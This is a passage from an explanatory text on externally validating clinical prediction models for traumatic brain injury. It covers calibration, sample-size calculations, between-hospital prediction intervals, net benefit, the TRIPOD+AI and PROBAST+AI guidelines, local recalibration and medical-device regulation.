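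Part of this correlation arises because the measure of difference includes the outcome itself. About 22% of the Johns Hopkins patients were free of cancer after five years, compared with 62% in Graz. That gap could account for most of the error, and a new intercept would remove much of the error. Each correlation also comes from only five cohorts, compared in 20 overlapping pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

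Bertsimas and colleagues then tried to build models that would work better on average. They divided the training patients into eight bands of predicted risk and gave each band the weight

share of the broader population in the band / share of training patients in the band

They estimated the broader population from a published meta-analysis. If a band held 10% of the training patients but 20% of the broader population, each patient in it counted twice. Weighting reduced the average calibration error for three of five training cohorts with surgery alone and four of five with chemotherapy. The reductions ranged from about 5% to more than 50%, and ranking barely changed.

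The team's explanation, that the benefit comes mainly from correcting concept shift, is doubtful. The weights depend only on a patient's predicted risk, so they change the mix of patients but not the outcomes of patients with the same predictors. If similar patients do better in another hospital because of better care, the weighting cannot directly correct for it.

For hospitals choosing among published models, Bertsimas and colleagues propose comparing only the cohorts' average outcomes. The difference in five-year outcomes between two cohorts correlated with calibration error at 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who had chemotherapy. But the best-calibrated model was not always useful. When the team applied the Graz model to patients in Cleveland, it gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%, which would rarely help a doctor decide whom to treat.

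The rule would have failed for TBI patients in Wuxi, where the IMPACT models overestimated deaths even though the death rate matched that of the IMPACT database. A hospital should compare age, severity and treatment as well as death rates.

### Can a model be updated too often?

Frequent updating can make a model's predictions change because of chance variation in the data. If a hospital treats 100 patients a year and re-estimates the intercept every year, its predictions could vary widely even when patients' true risks stay the same. With the TRACK-TBI margin of error, a patient whose true risk is 40% could get a prediction anywhere from 28% to 54%, depending on the year. The hospital can limit this variation by combining several years of data, keeping the new intercept close to the old one, and changing it only when the error is larger than chance would explain.

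Updating a model can also make poor care look normal. If treatment at a hospital gets worse and more patients die, a new intercept raises expected deaths to match observed deaths, so an audit no longer shows a problem. A hospital can avoid this by keeping an unchanged copy of the model for audit and using the updated one for forecasts. Recalibrating on national data also preserves comparisons between hospitals, although it would hide a nationwide decline.

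Where doctors withdraw life support more often than they used to, as in British intensive care, an updated model would show families a higher predicted risk of death for the patient. Part of that risk may reflect decisions to withdraw life support rather than the injury. The old model has the same problem, because its predictions include the withdrawal decisions made when it was developed.

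## What an external validation of clinical AI has to show

Many published tests of TBI models are less useful to a hospital than they seem. The patients may differ from the hospital's own, the researchers may have adjusted the model before testing it, or too few patients may have died for the result to be reliable. A useful test has to guard against each of these problems.

### A stated use and a fixed model

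The patients in a test must represent those for whom doctors will use the model, as Retel Helmrich and colleagues advise in their 2021 guidance on TBI research. "Adults with TBI" is too vague a description. If doctors want a forecast to discuss with the family on the third day, the test should include only patients still alive then, because some of the worst injured will have died. A model used to audit a hospital should be tested on every TBI patient who arrived.

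An external validation also has to reflect the period in which the model will be used. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, discuss a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients. Its developers fitted it on 66,705 people in 260 British hospitals and tested it on 8,239 people in London, where it had an AUC of 0.77, a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 0.96. Few TBI models have been tested on so many people. Riley and colleagues still call for a new validation, because vaccines and new treatments have been introduced since.

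Every step from the patient's record to the predicted risk must stay fixed during the test, including the model's equation, the units, the rule for missing values and any cutoff. Researchers who refit any of these on the new patients are testing a different model. Refitting probably explains the suspiciously perfect calibration of one model in the eICU database, described earlier.

Outside researchers can test a fixed model only if its developers publish it in full. In *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022) examined ten papers that introduced models later tested on TBI patients. According to their tables, only four gave the whole equation or enough detail to reconstruct it.

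### Enough patients

For years, researchers aimed for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, to get enough statistical power. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting that a model's calibration or ranking differs from a chosen value, according to *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six models on repeated samples from a large dataset and recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200.

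Riley and colleagues show that 100 patients are too few to assess a model's calibration reliably. They simulated 100 validation studies of the COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, and assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the studies. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. Many of these studies would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model was poorly calibrated.

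Their alternative is to decide how precise each result must be and calculate the number of patients from that. The researcher has to estimate some things in advance: how common the outcome will be, how well the model will perform, and how its predicted risks will be distributed. The study that developed the model is usually the best guide. The simplest of the calculations concerns the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E):

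standard error of ln(O/E) = √((1 − φ) / (nφ))

Here φ is the share of patients with the outcome and n is the number of patients. If φ is 0.43 and n is 423, the standard error is 0.056, so a ratio of 1 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.12. The study should include enough patients for the measure that needs the largest sample, which for the COVID-19 model was the calibration slope.

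| Measure | Width of confidence interval wanted | Patients needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, 30% threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The width of the interval is a matter of judgement. Narrowing the slope's interval from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the requirement to 2,137 patients, and Riley and colleagues doubt that the small gain in precision would justify recruiting so many more. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, the study should recruit 999 to have complete data on 949.

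The test of the IMPACT laboratory model in TRACK-TBI had 441 patients and 86 deaths, so it missed even the old target. It was still large enough to reveal a big error in the level of risk, because the interval for the intercept is well away from zero. It was too small to estimate the slope precisely. Yue and colleagues report an interval of 1.05 to 1.69. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, narrowing it from 0.64 to 0.3 would take about 4.6 times as many, or roughly 2,000 patients and 390 deaths.

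The CRASH results from the same cohort show that the number of deaths is a poor guide to how precisely a slope can be estimated. The CRASH CT model's slope for mortality, based on only 74 deaths, had an interval of 0.79 to 1.14, little more than half as wide. The CRASH group had more patients, and many had mild injuries, so predicted risks were more spread out, which makes the slope easier to estimate. A study restricted to severe injuries therefore needs more patients than one that covers the whole range of severity.

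### Calibration as well as ranking

A validation should report the AUC, the intercept, the slope and a plot of observed against predicted risk. Retel Helmrich and colleagues found 245 external validations of 18 TBI models, but studies had reported an intercept and slope for only eight of the models. Many studies relied on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gives a single p-value for whether predicted and observed risks differ. The test often misses real errors in small studies, and its p-value does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

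The calibration plot matters most near the risks at which doctors would change what they do. If a hospital acts on a predicted risk of 20%, an error at that level is harmful, even though an error at 90% may not be.

### Results for each hospital

A model that predicts half as many deaths as occur at one hospital and twice as many at another can look accurate on average. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports that a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg predicted an average of 1.02 cases for each one that occurred, across 12 studies and 10,014 patients. The confidence interval, 0.79 to 1.32, describes only the uncertainty in that average and doesn't directly show how accurate the model would be at another hospital.

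A prediction interval does. It gives the range in which the result at a new hospital will probably fall:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, τ is the standard deviation of the true results across hospitals, and t is a multiplier slightly above 2 unless there are very few hospitals. As a study adds hospitals, SE shrinks towards zero, but τ does not.

Van Klaveren and colleagues fitted a model on 19 European centres in the CRASH trial. Its average intercept across those centres was close to zero, but the centres' own intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.82. If we take that figure as the between-centre standard deviation (τ) and weight the centres equally, the confidence interval for the average intercept is about −0.4 to 0.4, while the prediction interval for a new centre is about −1.8 to 1.8. For a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, the confidence interval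 corresponds to a true risk of 40% to 60%, and the prediction interval to 14% to 86%.

Even that interval applies only if the new centre resembles the old ones. Outside Europe, the same model had an average intercept of 1.44 and a similar spread, so around a third of those centres would have had intercepts above the European prediction interval.

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, the TRIPOD-Cluster reporting guideline, recommends reporting results for each hospital or study and describing how much they vary, for instance with a prediction interval. Many papers instead report I², the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences rather than chance. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns against using I² to judge how large the differences are. If each hospital has thousands of patients, I² can be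 90% even when the differences between hospitals are trivial.

A TBI study should also report results separately for, at least, older and younger patients and mild and severe injuries, with the number of deaths in each group. The TRACK-TBI test of IMPACT had 43 older patients, too few to support a conclusion. A hospital should treat such a result as a lack of evidence about older people.

### Missing inputs

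Researchers often use a patient's eventual outcome to fill in a missing predictor, but a doctor making a prognosis doesn't know the outcome yet. If the eyes are too swollen to examine the pupils, or a laboratory result is late, the doctor needs a rule that works with what is known at that moment, such as switching to a simpler version of the model. The validation should apply that rule to patients with missing predictors and report how well the predictions matched their outcomes.

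An external validation should also check that every predictor is available when the forecast is made. The XGBoost model from the Chinese registry uses emergency procedures as predictors, so a hospital could not run it when a patient arrives. The IMPACT core model avoids most of these problems because it uses only age and two bedside signs.

### Familiar and unfamiliar patients

A model can perform poorly in a new hospital because the model is bad or because the patients differ from those it was built for. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary external validation combines these two effects in one figure, and that the right way to separate them depends on where doctors will use the model.

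If the model will be used only in its original hospitals, the outside data are used to test how it performs on different patients. The researchers first give more weight to outside patients who resemble the original ones and check whether the model then performs as well as it did in the original hospitals. Next, they measure how quickly its performance falls as patients become less similar to the original ones. If the model will be used in the new hospital, it also has to work for patients there who differ from the original ones, and the researchers report results for similar and dissimilar patients separately.

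To measure familiarity, the team uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. After training on the development cohort, it reconstructs the data of similar patients well and of unusual patients badly, so a larger error indicates a less familiar patient. Earlier methods needed the original patients' data for every new comparison, but an autoencoder can be trained once and sent to other hospitals without the patients' records.

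The team tried this on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. They fitted a regression to predict death within 30 days using four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test. In four of the five tests, the model did worse at the outside hospital than on patients from the hospitals used to fit it. Weighting the outside patients to resemble the original ones reduced or removed the gap in three of those four tests. The gap persisted at Hospital 5, where surgeons reached the heart through the groin in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. At all five hospitals, the errors were clearly larger for patients unlike those used to fit the model.

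That last finding is weaker than it looks because the team measured error with the Brier score, and even perfect forecasts get a worse Brier score when the risk is higher. If every patient in a group has a 3% risk of death and the model predicts 3%, the expected score is 0.03. At a 10% risk it is 0.09. The model's error may therefore have been higher for unfamiliar patients only because they were sicker. There were also few deaths to analyze, since 3.3% of the patients died, about 45 at Hospital 5 and 70 to 81 at each of the others.

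The distinction is still useful for TBI. IMPACT predicted too many deaths in TRACK-TBI. The older age of today's patients cannot be the main cause, because the error was large among adults under 65, who are closer in age to the original patients. The autoencoder would not detect some of the most important differences in TBI, because it can only compare what staff recorded. For example, it could not distinguish a sedated patient with a motor score of 1 from an unsedated patient with the same score.

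### Usefulness for a decision

Accurate forecasts are worth little if they would not change what anyone does. Net benefit puts a number on this. It assumes that doctors act when the predicted risk reaches some threshold, and it weighs the patients they are right to act on against those they act on needlessly:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP (true positives) is the number of patients above the threshold who have the outcome, FP (false positives) is the number above it who do not, and p is the threshold. The last term, p/(1 − p), is the weight given to each false positive. Doctors who act at a risk of 40% are willing to treat three patients needlessly to treat two who need it, so the formula subtracts two thirds (0.4/0.6) of a true positive for each false positive.

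Suppose the imaginary hospital from earlier has no brain surgeons but can send patients to a specialist centre with few beds. Of its 300 patients, 100 have a true risk of death of 80%, 100 have a risk of 50% and 100 have a risk of 20%. Its doctors agree to transfer anyone with a risk of at least 40%. One model predicts every risk correctly. The other halves the odds of death, so it gives the three groups risks of 67%, 33% and 11%.

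| Policy | Transferred, would die | Transferred, would survive | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer everyone | 150 | 150 | 0.17 |
| Use the accurate model | 130 | 70 | 0.28 |
| Use the model with halved odds | 80 | 20 | 0.22 |

For the accurate model, net benefit is 130/300 − (70/300) × (2/3) = 0.28. Both models have an AUC of 0.77, but the second would not transfer anyone in the middle group. The difference in net benefit, 0.056, is equivalent to about 17 more needed transfers among the 300 patients, with no more needless ones. Both models have a higher net benefit than transferring everyone. At a threshold of 15%, the accurate model would recommend transferring all 300 patients, so the hospital wouldn't need it.

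Net benefit assumes that the patients who would die are the ones who gain from treatment, which is doubtful in TBI. Some patients with an 80% risk of death may be beyond help, and those at intermediate risk may gain most from surgery. Net benefit also does not suit conversations with families, where there is no agreed risk threshold and should not be one. Calibration and an honest statement of uncertainty matter more for that use.

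### Effects on care

An external validation, however large, cannot show that patients do better when doctors see a model's forecasts. Doctors may ignore or misread the forecasts, or act on them in a way that makes a wrong forecast come true. Showing a benefit requires a study in which some doctors have the model and others do not.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists separate reporting guidelines for studies of AI in clinical use: DECIDE-AI for the first small studies, which look at safety and how staff interact with the system, and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. In TBI, it would make sense to randomise whole hospitals, since a doctor who has used the model for one patient may think differently about the next. The trial should compare recovery at six months or later and record how often and how early doctors withdraw life support.

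### What authors should report and readers should judge

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items for papers that develop or test a prediction model, whether by regression or machine learning. It replaced a version from 2015. For a validation, it asks authors to state, among other things:

- the intended patients, users and place in the care pathway
- how they arrived at the number of patients, and why it was enough
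- how they calculated the predictions and handled missing data
- how the new patients differ from the original ones
- performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups
- any variation between hospitals, if they examined it
- any updating of the model, with the results before and after

The checklist's item on what to do when an input is poor or unavailable applies only to papers that develop a model, so a validation can follow the whole checklist without testing this, a gap that matters for bedside use. The checklist also draws mainly on advice from Europe and North America, where 179 of the 200 people who completed the second survey used to draft it were based. Three were in South America and one was in Africa.

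TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting, so a paper that fully describes a bad study can satisfy every item. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a system for scoring how fully papers comply, which should make it easier to compare fields.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for judging the study itself. The tool has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, grouped under patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. Readers use the answers to rate the quality of the development and the risk of bias in the test, meaning the risk that the reported performance is systematically wrong. They separately rate whether the study fits their own patients and purpose. Keeping development and testing apart is sensible, because how well a model was built doesn't determine how well it was tested.

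Several of the questions would have revealed problems in the TBI studies described earlier. One is whether researchers tested the model on data with the natural share of events, which they did not do for the Leuven pressure model. Another is whether information from the test patients could have leaked into training. A third is whether the people who assessed the outcome were unaware of the predictors. In TBI, this is only a partial safeguard, because the doctors who withdrew life support knew the pupil reactions, so the predictors influenced the deaths themselves.

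### Do poor methods go with poor performance?

Retel Helmrich and colleagues tested this for TBI in their 2022 study, using the original 2019 version of PROBAST. They rated the ten papers that introduced the 18 models. The IMPACT paper and a 2005 paper by Hukkelhoven and colleagues had a low risk of bias. Six papers had a high risk, usually because of small samples, poor handling of missing data or weak internal validation. The risk was unclear for the CRASH paper and one other.

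The team then calculated how much of each model's ranking ability survived in new patients:

change = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 therefore counts as a loss of 50%.

| Risk of bias in development | Validations | Median original AUC | Median AUC in new patients | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 139 | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8% |
| Unclear | 61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% |
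| High | 45 | 0.86 | 0.79 | −18% |

The change was 32 percentage points worse for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, after adjusting for repeated tests of the same model and for differences between trials and cohorts. The researchers conclude that poor methods lead to poorer performance in new patients.

The medians suggest that poor methods exaggerated the models' original results more than they damaged the models themselves. In new patients, models at high risk of bias ranked patients about as well as low-risk models (median AUC 0.79 against 0.80), and models with an unclear rating did best. The high-risk models differed in their original AUCs, which were implausibly high. A hospital reading a new paper therefore still has strong reason to distrust an impressive AUC from a small study with weak internal validation.

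The comparison also rests on very few models. IMPACT accounts for 127 of the 139 validations in the low-risk group. Three of the six high-risk papers describe general intensive-care scores not designed for TBI. The study did not compare calibration, where IMPACT has performed worst, and it did not rate the quality of the validations.

### One large test or repeated local checks

There is no agreed number of validations after which a model counts as proven, and those who favour recurring local validation would put most of the effort into checking models against each hospital's own data. How much work this takes depends on the outcome being predicted. Hospitals already record deaths on their wards, so checking a forecast of death in hospital takes little more than an analyst's time. Checking a forecast of disability at six months requires staff who can trace and interview patients every year.

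Small numbers are the other obstacle. At a hospital with 100 suitable patients a year, of whom 25 die, the formula for O/E gives an interval of 0.71 to 1.40 even if the model is perfect. One year of data would therefore be too little to tell a good model from one that is wrong by a quarter. Four years of data would narrow the interval to between 0.84 and 1.19, but care might have changed by then.

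That does not make small samples worthless. When a hospital combines its own estimate of the intercept with the average from other hospitals, the best weight for its own estimate is roughly

τ² / (τ² + v/n)

where τ is again the spread between hospitals, n is the number of local patients and v is about 7.8 for patients like those in TRACK-TBI. With the spread found in the European CRASH centres (0.82), a hospital with 100 patients should give its own data 90% of the weight, and one with only 20 patients about 63%. If hospitals differed much less, with a τ of 0.3, the figures would be 54% and 19%. These weights are approximate, especially for 20 patients.

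A hospital cannot tell how far to trust its own small sample without knowing how much hospitals vary, and only a study of many hospitals can measure that. *Assessment of heterogeneity in an individual participant data meta-analysis of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Nieboer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates methods for doing so with deaths at six months in 15 TBI studies. The practical course for a small hospital is to rely on large multicentre tests for how well the model ranks patients and for its calibration slope, and to use its own patients mainly to check the overall level of risk. That check should start before doctors see the forecasts, because their reactions can change the outcomes. Hospitals in a national registry can share the cost of the analysis and still get separate results.

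### Rules for medical devices

Companies that sell prediction models as software face legal requirements, although Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as "largely unregulated". Their description fits a published formula that a doctor works out by hand. Regulators in Europe and the United States have been revising how they apply those legal requirements to AI, so the laws as passed don't fully describe the current rules.

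The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lists prediction and prognosis among the purposes that can make software a medical device. Software that informs treatment decisions needs review by an independent body, and it falls into the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool meant to inform the withdrawal of life support would seem to belong in that class. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence and keep collecting it after the product is on sale. The rules are lighter for a hospital that builds a model for its own patients, if it does not pass the model to others and no equivalent product meets its needs. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy for AI devices that need independent review.

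In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from regulation as a medical device, if the doctor can review the basis for each recommendation and the software does not analyse medical images or signals. A network that reads CT scans therefore counts as a device, while a simple regression with visible weights may not. Since 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration approve a manufacturer's plan for future updates in advance, and such a plan could cover regular recalibration. Neither the European regulation nor the American statutes set a minimum number of patients or hospitals for an external validation. A hospital that buys an authorised product therefore still has to ask for results by centre and check the forecasts on its own patients.
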